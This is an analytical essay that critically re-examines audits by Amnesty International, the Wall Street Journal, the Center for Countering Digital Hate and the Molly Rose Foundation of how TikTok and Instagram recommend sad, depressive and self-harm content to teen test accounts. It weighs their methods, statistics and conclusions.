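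Even the fastest of Amnesty's automated accounts needed more than twice as many videos as the Journal's kentucky_96, whose feed turned toward sad content after 224. One possible reason is that Amnesty's software could respond only to words in the description, while the Journal's could also recognise images, so it would have found more sad videos to replay. The accounts that Amnesty's researchers operated by hand, which could respond to any sad video, drifted faster. TikTok had also changed its system since 2021, and the Journal's 93% and Amnesty's 40% to 55% were counted differently. The gap is therefore weak evidence that TikTok's changes worked. Amnesty saw no sign that unrelated videos broke up the runs of sad ones enough to reduce the risk. In Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), TikTok was showing depressive videos within an hour to French teen accounts that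 signalled an interest in sadness or mental health.

The mixed accounts didn't drift. Like the broad accounts, they had to replay mental-health videos, but under 1% of the videos in the US feeds contained a listed term. At the pace of the other accounts, a mixed account probably saw fewer than 25 such videos in ten hours, while it could replay general-interest videos often. A broad account had nothing else to replay, so even a few sad videos in the first hour would have dominated its signals.

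Adding a second interest to the invented model gives a similar result. If a new feed is 1% sad and 30% general-interest, and the account replays both kinds and skips the rest, both shares grow. Because the account treats them equally, there are always 30 general-interest videos for every sad one, so the sad share cannot exceed 1 in 31, or about 3%. Amnesty gives much the same explanation, noting that the list of general terms was three times as long and that TikTok probably has far more videos to match it.

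Judging by the mixed accounts, replaying sad videos did not fill a feed with them unless the account replayed almost nothing else. A teenager who watches sad, football and cooking videos to the end would be closer to the mixed group. According to 9to5Mac, the Journal's accounts with diverse interests did see their feeds narrow quickly. But a feed can narrow to several interests without becoming sadder, so the two findings are compatible.

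Unexpectedly, three of the five US control accounts, which were not instructed to replay anything about mental health, received more videos with listed terms than the mixed accounts did. The share reached 12% (six videos) in one stretch of 50. Amnesty suggests that some general terms may also have appeared on these videos, or that the videos were popular. The first explanation is plausible because the general list includes everyday words about health, storytelling and relationship advice. Differences of a few percentage points between groups therefore mean little, but the difference between 3% and 50% is too large to explain this way.

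### When the sad videos ran short

Amnesty's researchers used the narrowing accounts to show what happens to a teenager who moves on to bleaker videos. They expected the share of mental-health videos to rise steadily, but it fell once the US accounts switched to the narrow list after day five.

Amnesty attributes the fall to a scarcity of matching videos. In four of the five accounts, fewer than 1% of the recommended videos contained a term from the narrow list, both before and after the switch. An account that had been replaying dozens of videos an hour would have found perhaps one or two. Amnesty argues that, with so few replays to use, the system probably relied on other information, such as what was popular that day. One of the US accounts on the broad list had its first peak on day eight, so the platform hadn't run out of sad videos in general.

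The explanation is incomplete because the accounts were still sending signals. They were now skipping most of the sad videos that they would have replayed the day before, and TikTok's system predicts skips as well as replays. The estimate may have faded because nothing renewed it, or the skips may have pushed it down. Researchers could test which happened by adding a group that, after the fifth day, watches every video for the same length of time. That group would show no preference, so any drop in sad videos in its feed would have to come from fading.

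In either case, the estimate depended heavily on recent watching. Five hours of consistent replays did not keep the feed sad once the replays stopped. The invented model doesn't reproduce this, because an account that starts to watch everything equally keeps whatever sad share its feed has already reached, even 50%. TikTok's system must therefore differ from the model. It may score each kind of video by how long the account watches it per showing, as in the click-percentage system that Pagan and colleagues simulated, or it may keep adding popular videos that gradually displace the old ones. Either would pull a feed back when the viewer's habits change.

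The Journal's accounts had the opposite result when they switched to watching only weight-loss videos, because those videos were plentiful and each one reinforced the estimate. Amnesty's accounts switched to something that TikTok rarely sent them. The two switches suggest that a feed follows a new rule only if enough matching videos arrive for the account to act on.

The Kenyan narrowing accounts give some support to this, because their feeds stayed steadier after the switch. One of the two remaining accounts had already drifted a long way, which Amnesty thinks kept the mental-health videos coming. If that account was receiving more videos from the narrow list, it would have had more to replay, but two accounts are too few to establish that.

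Real users describe feeds that are harder to change. "Luis", the student in Manila who told Amnesty about his low periods, said that his feed stayed sad on days when he felt very happy. A *Washington Post* analysis of the viewing histories of nearly 900 US TikTok users, summarised by the data site FlowingData, found that mental-health videos were "stickier" than many other kinds. Watching one brought more of them, and they were harder to remove from the feed afterwards.

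These accounts may differ from Luis's because a script changes its habits completely and at once. A person whose mood has lifted might still watch a familiar creator, or let a sad video run while deciding whether to skip it, and either would renew the system's estimate of their interest in sad videos. If so, the system could be just as responsive to Luis as it was to the US accounts, and his feed would stay sad because he was still partly watching. The system itself could also cause the difference, for example if months of viewing history fade more slowly than five days of it. We can't tell from the audit which explanation is right, because every account was new.

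### Were half the videos harmful?

Amnesty's main finding is that after five to six hours, almost one in two videos sent to accounts with an interest in mental health was related to mental health and potentially harmful. This was roughly ten times the volume sent to accounts without that interest. The "almost one in two" figure seems to come from the peak of 40% to 55%, but that range counts videos with a listed term, many of which weren't harmful.

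A human review of 540 videos gives a way to correct for this. The videos came from 20-minute samples of four accounts, one from each country in the broad and narrowing groups, on the first, sixth and tenth days. Three people classified each video separately, and the majority decided. They judged 62% of the videos with a listed term potentially harmful, and 18% of those without one.

Let *t* be the share of a feed with a listed term. If the reviewers' rates hold across the whole audit, the potentially harmful share is

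*h = 0.62t + 0.18(1 − t)*

When *t* is 40%, *h* is 24.8 + 10.8, or about 36%. When *t* is 55%, *h* is 34.1 + 8.1, or about 42%. At the peak, then, about 36% to 42% of the videos were potentially harmful, a large share but not quite "almost one in every two".

The researchers believe that counting terms underestimates the harmful share, and it does in the sample as a whole, where 21% of the videos had a listed term and 27% were potentially harmful. But the formula implies that counting terms overestimates the harmful share in the feeds with the most drift, where *t* is above about 32%, because more harmless videos have a listed term than harmful videos lack one.

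The corrected figures could be too low, however. The reviewers' rates are averages over three days, and once a feed has drifted, a video without a listed term is probably more likely to be sad than such a video was on the first day. The reviewers classed 17% of the first day's videos and 44% of the tenth day's as potentially harmful. For the formula to give 44%, nearly 60% of the tenth day's videos would need to have a listed term. If fewer did, the rates must have risen. The 44% is also uncertain, because it comes from roughly 180 videos in four feeds.

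Of the 147 videos Amnesty counted as potentially harmful, the largest category, with 68, showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Amnesty included these because a long run of them could make a vulnerable teenager feel worse, but it acknowledges that psychologists disagree about their value. Without this category, the potentially harmful share of the sample falls from 27% to 15%. Fifteen videos glamorised or trivialised depression, self-harm or suicide, and another five mentioned plans for suicide or self-harm or encouraged them. Together, these 20 videos made up just under 4% of the sample.

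The claim of ten times the volume is harder to check because the reviewers didn't watch any videos from the control accounts. The contrast in term counts is at least that large, at 40% to 55% against 2% to 4% or less. But nobody knows how many of the control accounts' other videos were potentially harmful. If the rate were 18%, as it was in the sad feeds, about 19% of the control accounts' videos would be harmful, and the accounts with an interest in mental health would have received only about twice as many. The true rate was almost certainly lower, which would make the ratio higher. A review of a few hundred control videos would have answered the question.

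### Measuring drift with the words that caused it

The study used the same 150 terms to decide which videos the accounts replayed and which videos counted as drift. Amnesty names this as a key limitation. TikTok's system can use hashtags and other details of a video to find similar ones, so an account that replays videos with certain hashtags will tend to receive more videos with those hashtags. The measure would then rise even if the videos were no sadder than before. For example, some of the terms are everyday words for feeling tired or hurt, which people also use on videos about sport or work.

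The reviewers' judgments didn't depend on the terms. The share of videos they judged potentially harmful rose from 17% to 44%, which is good evidence that the feeds' content had become darker as well as their hashtags. But the evidence comes from only four accounts, and Amnesty had all of them replay mental-health videos. No one reviewed the control accounts' videos, so the researchers couldn't check for a rise there, which would have pointed to a change on the platform.

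An account following the broad rule would also have skipped more than half of the potentially harmful videos it received, because about 76 of the 147 had no listed term, according to the percentages in the review. Amnesty notes that some of the most extreme posts had no descriptions or hashtags and seemed to be connected by shared sounds instead. The account would have replayed about 44 videos that weren't harmful. A system learning from this behaviour would have received contradictory signals about nearly identical videos, so the drift may have been slower than for a person who recognised and replayed every sad video.

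A person may recognise sad videos better than the software but also choose to replay far fewer of them. These differences would bias the audit in opposite directions, and it measures neither, so it may not underestimate what happens to real teenagers. All the terms were in English, while some young Kenyans also post and watch in other languages.

### What 31 accounts can establish

Amnesty considered 40 accounts too few for any statistical test and only described the differences between groups. This seems too cautious for the largest difference. In the US broad group, at least 20% of all the videos over the ten sessions had a listed term, compared with under 1% in the US mixed group. These figures suggest that every broad account had a higher share than every mixed account. If the rule made no difference, the chance of that ranking would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%, because there are 252 ways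 to choose which five of the ten accounts rank highest.

The calculation assumes that the accounts were independent and that the two groups differed only in the watching rule. Amnesty tried to run the groups at the same time, which makes these assumptions reasonable. So the audit is strong evidence that the watching rule caused the drift in the US, even though each group had only five accounts.

Other comparisons are much weaker. The US narrowing and broad groups differed only after day five, and the accounts varied so much that the size of the fall is uncertain. The Kenyan results are less reliable still. TikTok disabled nearly half of the accounts, and the remaining ones may not have been typical. For example, if TikTok was quicker to disable accounts that behaved repetitively, it could have removed those that would have drifted furthest. A comparison between the two countries would also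 have to account for the virtual private network, which only the Kenyan accounts used.

The spread within a single group is the most useful result for measuring the effect of mood. Four accounts in the US broad group passed 60% on their worst days and the fifth stayed below 45%, a difference of more than 15 percentage points, though all five followed the same rules. In the invented model, mood added only 0.8 points after three updates for a viewer with a strong preference. If a real teenager's feed became sad in the second hour and a script's feed took until the eighth day, her mood might not be the cause, because two scripts differed by that much. A study comparing people with scripts would need enough scripts under each rule to show how widely their feeds vary by chance, and the audits so far have had at most five in any comparable group.

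## Replaying one viewing history to new accounts

In Amnesty's 2023 audit, accounts that followed the same watching rule ended up with different viewing histories by chance. In 2025, Amnesty and its partners gave several new accounts the same history and compared what TikTok recommended to them, a technique called a *replay*.

### How the replay worked

The history came from one of three accounts that an Amnesty International researcher operated by hand in France in July and August 2025. All three were listed as 13-year-olds, and the researcher watched posts about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. The team downloaded one account's full history with TikTok's data-export tool. To work out how long each video had played, they measured the gap before the next one. They treated a gap of more than five minutes as a break between sessions, and ignored the last video of each session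 because nothing followed it.

Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapiezynski, two of the Northeastern University researchers who wrote *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, helped with the automated part. For each new account, the team followed the same steps:

1. They created an account listed as a 13-year-old, used a virtual private network to place it in France, and logged in on an Android phone.
2. Software made the account watch the first 150 videos in the recorded history, each for as long as the original account had.
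3. The team waited 30 minutes to give TikTok's system time to update its estimate.
4. They repeatedly requested the next eight recommendations until they had at least 201, without telling TikTok that the account had watched or skipped any of them.
5. They deleted the app and its data, changed the phone's advertising ID so that TikTok couldn't link the accounts, and started again.

They did the same with the first 200, 250, 300 and 393 videos (Amnesty elsewhere gives the last figure as 387). Two accounts replayed each history, and the team pooled their recommendations, which gave 402 videos per history. Reviewers then labelled which videos were sad or depressive and which were about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Amnesty counts 12 accounts in all, while Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds* counts 10. The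 other two were presumably the baseline accounts, which watched only harmless videos.

### Why neither loop can run

In a replay, researchers fix the list of videos before creating the account. The account plays those videos in the same order whatever TikTok recommends, so the feed can't affect what the account watches, and the estimate loop can't run. The mood loop can't run either, because software plays the videos.

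Collecting the recommendations could have changed the platform's estimate of each account's interests. Kaplan and colleagues note that scrolling past videos on a topic to record them counts as skipping, which reduces the share of recommendations on that topic, while playing them increases it. Requesting videos without reporting any viewing avoids both effects.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a copied history has the same effect as the original. They had one account watch cooking videos, copied its history to four new accounts, and collected 200 recommendations from each. All four copies received far more cooking videos than three accounts with no history, and there was no statistically significant difference between the copies and the original. The test could have missed a small difference, though. If the true share of cooking videos were 30%, their 99% confidence interval from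 200 videos would extend about 8 percentage points either way.

A replay does preserve whatever shaped the original viewing. The manual account's feed had already drifted while the researcher was using it, so some sad videos are in the list only because of the estimate loop. A real teenager's history would also contain the effect of her mood on what she watched. The replay would pass both effects to the new account, but neither could grow further.

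### What TikTok recommended

When rewatched sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, sad videos made up almost 13% of the recommendations, about 2.6 times that share. When rewatched sad videos made up 7.6% of the history, sad videos made up 16% of the recommendations, about 2.1 times that share. Amnesty concluded that TikTok's system continues to "multiply" the proportion of sad content when a child shows an interest in it.

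Self-harm videos in the history had less effect, but they still led to more self-harm recommendations. Sad and self-harm videos together made up at most 21.4% of recommendations. TikTok told Northeastern University that 95% of the content shown to the "pre-programmed bots" had nothing to do with self-harm. The two figures are compatible because TikTok's leaves out sad videos. If the 16% for sad videos and the 21.4% came from the same history, self-harm videos made up about 5% of its recommendations, which matches TikTok's figure.

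Northeastern University reported that the manual and automated accounts saw similar amounts of sad and depressive content, but Amnesty's figures don't support this. Up to half of the videos on the manual accounts were sad or depressive within 20 minutes, compared with 21.4% in the replay. Amnesty suggests the replay showed less because some videos in the original history were no longer available, which left the new accounts fewer sad videos to watch. It also suggests that a real user's phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup did.

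The sad and self-harm videos also had fewer views and comments than the harmless ones. Amnesty suggests that TikTok may not require such videos to be as popular before recommending them to an interested account. Or sad videos may be less popular in general, in which case any random selection would show the same difference.

### What "multiply" means

The ratios of 2.6 and 2.1 compare what an account watched with what TikTok then recommended. But TikTok recommends some sad videos to everyone. All three manual accounts received videos about sadness or disillusionment within five minutes, before they had shown any preference. So some of the 13% would have appeared whatever the viewing history contained.

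The baseline accounts measure that background, so subtracting their sad share would leave the part due to the history. Amnesty plots them on its graphs but gives no figure for them in the text, and the estimated effect of the history depends heavily on that figure. If 3% of the baseline recommendations were sad, the two histories added about 10 and 13 percentage points, or roughly two points for every point of sad videos in the history. If 7.5% were sad, the histories added only 5.5 and 8.5 points, or about 1.1 for every point. A straight line through the two published results reaches about 7.5% when the history has no sad videos, so the higher baseline would fit them well.

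Baselines can differ a lot between topics. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, accounts that skipped everything still received 8.5% cooking videos but only 1.5% fitness videos. Amnesty's baseline accounts watched harmless videos, which gave TikTok other interests to cater to. They may have received fewer sad videos than an account with no history, in which case subtracting their share would slightly overstate the effect of the replayed history.

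In its press release *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people* (2025), Amnesty International says the system "more than doubled the share of recommended sad or depressive content". Readers could take this to mean the accounts received twice as many sad videos as they otherwise would have. For the history with 4.9% sad videos, that is true only if sad videos would otherwise have made up less than about 6.5% of recommendations.

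The team also counted the two shares differently. Amnesty International's *Entraîné·e·s dans le « Rabbit Hole »*, the French edition, explains the share in the history more clearly than the English one. A video in the history counted only if it was on the subject and the original account had played it for more than 1.75 times its length. Sad videos that the researcher skipped by mistake didn't count, but every recommended video that the reviewers agreed was sad did. If the researcher missed one sad video in five, the first history was really 6.1% sad, and the ratio falls from 2.6 to 2.1. Leaving out disputed videos, however, lowers the recommended share and therefore the ratio.

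A bigger difficulty is that the sad videos' share of the history counts skipped videos in the total, while TikTok's system learns from how long each video plays. The table gives an estimate of the sad videos' share of watch time, assuming that all videos are the same length, that the account plays each rewatched video twice, and that it leaves the others a fifth of the way through. The researcher also rewatched mental-health videos that weren't sad, and the estimate depends on how many.

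| Other rewatched videos, as a share of the history | Watch time on sad videos, 4.9% history | Watch time on sad videos, 7.6% history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 45% |
| 20% | 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 8% | 12% |
| *Sad videos among the recommendations* | *almost 13%* | *16%* |

If the account rewatched only sad videos, those videos took up at least a third of its watch time, and TikTok's recommendations were much less sad than what the account watched. If it also rewatched other mental-health videos, and these made up half of the history, the recommendations were sadder than what it watched. The second case is plausible because the manual feeds were almost entirely about mental health within 20 minutes. Amnesty's team had the estimated playing times and could have calculated the sad videos' actual share of watch time. Without that share, the experiment shows that watching sad videos brought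 more of them, but it is unclear whether TikTok amplified the account's interest.

### Where the drift would stop

Researchers could extend this experiment to predict how sad a live feed would eventually become. They would replay histories with many different sad shares, *s*, and measure the sad share of the recommendations, *R*, that each one produces. If an account then watched its recommendations under the same rule, they would become its next history. The feed would get sadder where *R* is above *s*, get less sad where *R* is below *s*, and stop drifting where the two are equal.

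Amnesty's graphs include a diagonal line where the share of problematic videos in the feed equals their share in the viewing history. The results for sad videos lie above the line, so a live account following the same rule should have drifted further. Amnesty correctly says that any upward trend, even below the line, means that watching more problematic videos brings more of them. Below the line, however, the feed contains a smaller share of these videos than the history does, so it would become less sad over time.

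The stopping point depends on the slope of the curve, which is how many percentage points sad recommendations rise for each extra point of sad videos in the history. The published results are consistent with a wide range of slopes. With 402 videos per history, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 17% for the first result and about 13% to 20% for the second. The table shows four straight lines that all pass through the first result and fall well inside the interval for the second.

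| Slope | Predicted sad share at 7.6% | Where the drift stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.4% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 14.9% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 86% |
| 1.1 | 16.0% | Never, on this line |

The predictions at 7.6% differ by less than two points, but they lead to feeds that range from one-fifth sad to almost entirely sad. The sad share levels off if the slope is below 1 and keeps climbing if it is above 1, and the margin of error includes both possibilities. A real curve would probably also bend, because TikTok limits repetition.

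Adding sadder histories would improve the estimate of the slope more than adding accounts would. The two published histories differ by only 2.7 points in their share of sad content, so an error of a few points in the recommendations changes the slope by up to about 1.8 in either direction. If one history were 5% sad and another 50%, the same number of accounts would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.13.

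The histories would also need to be the same length. Amnesty's five were each the first part of a single list, so histories with different shares of sad videos also had different lengths. TikTok's system has more data after 393 videos than after 150, and it might recommend more sad videos to the account with the longer history even if both histories had the same proportion of them. Researchers could avoid this by using histories of, say, 300 videos each and varying only the proportion of sad ones.

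### One history and twelve accounts

Every replaying account copied the same person's viewing, so the experiment can show how consistently TikTok responds to that history, but not whether it would respond the same way to another account's history of sad videos. Amnesty calls its sample relatively small, and ten accounts replaying ten different histories would have been more informative about teenagers in general.

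Even the consistency of the results is hard to judge, because Amnesty pooled the two accounts for each history. The confidence intervals treat the 402 videos as independent, but TikTok formed only two estimates, one per account, and a chance run of sad videos on one account counts in full towards the total. Accounts that replay the same history should differ less than those in the 2023 audit did, and separate results for each account would have shown how much less.

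The new accounts' exported histories were also missing 10–15% of the videos they had played. The longest, for example, contained 355 videos instead of 393. The team counted only the videos in the export, which is right if TikTok never registered the others. But if TikTok's recommender used those views and only the export left them out, the shares are wrong. If the 7.6% refers to the longest history, it represents 27 rewatched sad videos out of 355. If ten of the 38 missing videos were also rewatched sad ones, the true share was 37 out of 393, or 9.4%, and the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.7. If none were, it rises to 2.3.

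The new accounts could not watch videos that had disappeared from TikTok by the time of the replay. Some of these may have broken TikTok's rules, and those were probably among the most extreme. The replay may therefore understate how strongly TikTok responded to self-harm videos in particular.

The results are from TikTok in France in the summer of 2025. Sapiezynski told Northeastern University that the team hadn't measured other countries, and that TikTok might moderate English-language videos more thoroughly. Mosnar and colleagues found that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and that the results of those audits held only briefly, so a replay in 2026 could well produce a different curve.

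### Other audits from 2025 and 2026

Amnesty's experiment appears to be the only replay audit of sad content from these two years. Kaplan and colleagues used the same technique for cooking, fitness and sports betting. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) studied TikTok's response to topics and sentiments, using software that chose interactions, such as likes, to push the feed towards a target. That approach can show how far someone could push a feed, whereas a replay shows how the feed responds to one viewing history.

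*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* is closer in subject, but its 30 accounts used live feeds for a week in January 2026, with the estimate loop running. Mental-health videos made up about 45% of daily recommendations for the accounts that watched them for longer, and about 11% to 20% for accounts that avoided them or watched every video for the same few seconds. The 45% is well above the replay's 16%, as expected if a feed keeps drifting after the first few hundred videos, but it covers all mental-health videos, not only sad ones. The accounts also began by searching for mental-health topics, so the 11% to 20% isn't a clean baseline for Amnesty's results.

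TikTok's other objection to the French study was that it had "no regard for how real people use TikTok". The replay is open to that criticism because a researcher following instructions produced the history. Researchers could replay real users' histories instead, as they have already done on YouTube. The News International's *Research explores how TikTok's recommendation system may influence teen beliefs* reported that a team led by Georgia Tech had collected TikTok data from more than 10,000 British teenagers who volunteered it. Data like this would include the histories of teenagers who watch sad videos among many other things. If some of the volunteers had also recorded their moods, researchers could replay one week of viewing from before a low period and one from during it, and compare how sad TikTok's recommendations were after each.

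## Tests run by people posing as teenagers

The viewing history that Amnesty replayed in 2025 came from a *tester-run account*, a fake account that a person operates by following written instructions. Advocacy groups have run such accounts on TikTok and Instagram for anything from half an hour to several months. A tester can tell that a video is sad from a face, a song or a few words on the screen, whereas Amnesty's software could use only the description and hashtags. But a tester who feels worse after forty sad videos might linger on the forty-first, so these tests can't rule out the mood loop the way a script can. How much the tester's mood can affect their viewing depends on the instructions.

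### Eight accounts, half an hour each

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, opened eight TikTok accounts for its report *Deadly by Design* (2022). Each account had a listed age of 13, and there were two each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In each country, one account had a randomly generated female name and the other had a username containing "loseweight". The Center chose that phrase because Reset, a technology-reform group, had found that Instagram users who promote eating disorders often pick usernames with related words.

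When a video about body image, mental health or eating disorders appeared, the researchers watched it for ten seconds and liked it. They immediately swiped past everything else. They recorded the first 30 minutes on each account and sorted the 595 relevant videos into four categories.

| Category | Four accounts with ordinary usernames | Four accounts with "loseweight" |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
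| Body image | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |
| Total | 220 | 375 |

The Center's headline was that TikTok recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes, which was the shortest time among the four ordinary accounts. In 2.6 minutes the researcher could have liked at most 15 videos, and probably liked far fewer, so TikTok may have been showing the account what it shows any new teenager. The four accounts received six videos about self-harm or suicide in a combined two hours, an average of one every 20 minutes.

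The Center also reported that the ordinary accounts received a video about body image or mental health every 39 seconds. Nearly half of those videos were about body image, a category that covered diets, cosmetic surgery, beauty products and all weight-loss videos, even those with healthy advice. The Center didn't separate supportive or educational videos from the rest in any category, because researchers often couldn't tell what a creator intended. If we count only videos about mental health, self-harm and suicide, the interval is 69 seconds.

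The number of seconds between sad videos also depends on how fast the researchers swiped. Someone who leaves a dull video after one second reaches the next sad one sooner than someone who watches it for ten, even if their feeds are identical. A percentage of the feed avoids this problem. On the Center's "loseweight" accounts, mental-health videos rose from 6% of the feed in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten. That is fast drift, but the Center had no control account that skipped everything, so some of the rise could have had other causes.

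### Can four pairs show that the username mattered?

The "loseweight" accounts received 74 videos about self-harm or suicide and the ordinary accounts received six. The Center reported this as 12 times as many and concluded that TikTok identifies a user's vulnerability and "capitalizes on it".

The researchers liked each of these 80 videos, and each like presumably made the next such video more likely. An account that happened to receive two in its first five minutes might end the half hour with thirty, while an account that received none might end with none. Because this feedback loop can turn a small early accident into a large difference, the Center effectively had four comparisons, one per country. Chance could hardly produce a split of 74 to 6 among 80 independent videos, but it could more easily do so here.

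If the username made no difference, the "loseweight" account would still come out ahead in all four countries one time in 16, or about 6%. That is the strongest result four pairs can give, and it misses the conventional 5% threshold. Ranking all eight accounts together, regardless of country, allows a stronger result, since all four "loseweight" accounts would outrank the other four by chance only one time in 70. The totals don't show whether either of these things happened, because one account with 60 self-harm videos and three others with four or five each would also add up to 74. With ten pairs, winning in nine countries would have been enough, since chance produces at least nine wins only about 1% of the time.

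The other rows of the table make the Center's explanation less likely. If TikTok had treated the username as a sign of interest in losing weight, those accounts should have received more videos about weight and eating. They received 52 videos about body image or eating disorders, while the ordinary accounts received 116. TikTok might associate such usernames with people who watch sad videos, since it uses other users' activity in its predictions. It is at least as plausible that one or two of the "loseweight" accounts received more sad videos early on, and that these crowded out the other topics the researchers had shown interest in.

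The testers could also have unintentionally influenced the result. They had to decide within a second or two whether a video was about mental health, and may have been more willing to like a borderline video on an account they thought of as vulnerable. The Center could have prevented this by having someone else create the accounts and hide the usernames from the testers.

The study is decent evidence that new accounts drift quickly when a person likes every relevant video, but weak evidence that the username affected the drift.

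### Amnesty's testers in four countries

Amnesty International's 2023 audit included a small manual experiment in addition to its automated accounts. Amnesty and AI Forensics set up one new account each for the United States, the Philippines and Kenya, with the user's age again given as 13, and used virtual private networks to set the locations. A researcher scrolled through each feed for an hour, recording the screen and watching any post related to sadness or mental health two to three times.

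In 2025, Amnesty International ran three French accounts, two listed as girls and one as a boy, using a two-viewing rule that created a history of replayed videos. The researcher did this for three to four hours, in hour-long sessions on different days.

| Account | When the feed had turned | Share of videos after that | What Amnesty counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | 20th video, under 3 minutes | 57% | Videos related to mental-health issues |
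| Philippines, 2023 | 12 minutes | 58% | Potentially harmful videos about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide |
| Kenya, 2023 | 20 minutes | 72% | Videos related to mental-health struggles |
| France, 2025 (three accounts) | 15 to 20 minutes | Almost all, with up to half sad or depressive | Videos related to mental health |

The percentages for 2023 are similar, but only the Philippine figure is limited to videos that Amnesty considered potentially harmful. Amnesty also began each count after the feed had already shifted toward sad content, which raises the result. The Kenyan tester's 72% covers the last 40 minutes. Over the full hour it would be closer to half, because the first 20 minutes contained few such videos.

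The American account's feed turned sad so quickly that the change is hard to explain by learning alone. Its fourth video was already sad, and the feed had turned by the 20th, when the tester could have rewatched only a few. The French accounts also received sad videos before they had shown any preference. A new account's feed depends partly on what is popular that day, and on some days that seems to include a lot of sad videos.

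The French accounts ran long enough to show a change in the kind of video as well as the amount. Two of the three received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did in under three hours. In the third and fourth hours, both accounts listed as girls received videos that stated or alluded to ways of dying. The researcher's instructions stayed the same throughout and gave a melancholy song and a video about suicide two viewings each, so they did not increasingly favor darker videos.

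TikTok's system may have moved towards darker videos because similar accounts had watched them. Volume alone could also be the cause, since an account that sees several hundred sad videos will eventually be shown the rarer kinds. Amnesty describes a rapid increase in the third and fourth hours, which favours the first explanation. Measuring suicide-related videos as a share of all sad videos in each hour would help to decide between the two.

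In its 2023 letters to Amnesty, TikTok pointed to its ban on content that promotes suicide or self-harm, its limits on repetitive videos, an option to reset the feed and its work with mental-health organisations. It answered another letter from Amnesty in March 2025 by listing well-being measures, most of which already existed in 2023. It objected to the French study only after publication.

### Why people were faster than software

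In 2023, the feeds of Amnesty's tester-run accounts turned toward sad content in under 21 minutes, while those of its automated accounts took four to five hours. Feedback between the testers' moods and their feeds could explain why the drift was more than 11 times as fast, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

The gap is smaller when counted in videos instead of hours, but the software still needed about five times as many, or more. The automated accounts received roughly 200 to 250 videos an hour, so four to five hours is about 800 to 1,250 videos. The Kenyan tester, whose feed turned most slowly, reached the 25th video after three minutes. At that pace, 20 minutes is about 170 videos, and probably fewer because rewatching takes time.

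Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the software is worse than a person at recognizing potentially harmful videos. In the sample that reviewers checked, it would have replayed only about 71 of the 147 potentially harmful videos, while a tester would have replayed nearly all of them. The software would also have replayed about 44 of the 393 other videos.

We can use the invented model from earlier to show how much this matters. Suppose again that a replayed video counts as two plays and a skipped one as a fifth of a play. If we count the videos that reviewers called "potentially harmful" as the sad ones, the software plays the average sad video 1.07 times and the average other video 0.4 times. All three viewers in the table have a fixed mood and start with a feed in which 5% of the videos are sad.

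| Viewer | Plays per sad video | Plays per other video | Updates until half the feed is sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with a list of terms | 1.07 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Person who watches every sad video twice | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Person who watches every sad video three times | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |

The person reaches a half-sad feed in less than half the time, without any change of mood. The bottom row covers the choice between two and three viewings that the 2023 instructions allowed. Recognising the videos saved five updates, whereas a sinking mood that pushed the tester from two viewings to three, even from the first video, would have saved one.

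The feed of the *Wall Street Journal*'s scripted account, kentucky_96, drifted toward sad content in about 36 minutes, much closer to the time for Amnesty's testers than for Amnesty's software. The *Journal*'s software could recognise images as well as hashtags. It ran on TikTok's 2021 system, so the comparison isn't exact, but a script with better recognition can evidently make a feed drift within an hour without having a mood.

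The timing also counts against the mood loop, which needs a run of sad videos before it can start. The American account's feed had shifted toward sad content in under three minutes. Some testers may well have felt worse by the end of the hour, but their feeds already differed from those of the software-run accounts by then.

The French replay copied a tester's choices and viewing times, including any effect the tester's mood had on them, yet it received far fewer sad recommendations than the tester-run accounts. Something besides recognition must also matter, such as the extra information that a real user's phone may send to TikTok.

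Researchers could separate these causes by giving a tester the software's list of terms and having the tester replay only videos whose descriptions contained one of them, however sad the others looked. If the feed then drifted as slowly as the automated ones, testers' ability to recognize sad videos that the software misses would explain the gap. If it drifted faster, the researchers could examine the phone, the tester's hesitation before each skip, and the tester's mood.

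### Feeds that were already full

The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* reports the highest percentages of any of these tests. The Foundation is a British charity named after Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose death a coroner linked in part to harmful content on social media. In May and June 2025, its researchers used accounts they had registered as a 15-year-old girl in the United Kingdom to watch 300 recommended Reels on Instagram and 342 recommended videos on TikTok. They judged 97% of the Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos likely to be harmful.

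The researchers had already used the accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to browse posts under hashtags associated with suicide, self-harm and depression, which the Foundation says "trained" the platforms' algorithms on its interest in these topics. The Foundation didn't measure the feeds before this browsing, so the 96% and 97% describe them only after months of it. These figures can't show how quickly the feeds changed, or how much of the change came from watching rather than from browsing hashtags.

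Both platforms had introduced a prompt that lets users say whether a recommended video interests them, and anyone who answers yes receives a notice that they will see more of the same for the next 30 days. The researchers also repeatedly answered yes to harmful videos. If they did this on the accounts whose videos they were counting, the platforms were partly responding to an explicit request.

The Foundation counted a video as harmful if it promoted suicide or self-harm, referred to methods, referred to suicidal or self-harming thoughts, or contained themes of intense hopelessness and misery. The last category alone accounts for the whole 97% of Instagram Reels counted as harmful. The other three together cover at most 72%, so at least a quarter of the Reels were counted as harmful only because they were intensely sad. The Foundation argues that such videos become dangerous when a teenager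 watches many of them in a row.

The Foundation also reviewed the most popular posts under the hashtags it had browsed, about 460 on Instagram and 515 on TikTok. The table compares these posts with those the platforms then recommended.

| Content | Instagram, popular hashtag posts | Instagram, recommended Reels | TikTok, popular hashtag posts | TikTok, recommended videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes or glorifies suicide or self-harm | 5% | 8% | 3% | 8% |
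| Refers to methods | 3% | 20% | 2% | 16% |
| Refers to suicidal or self-harming thoughts | 14% | 44% | 22% | 55% |
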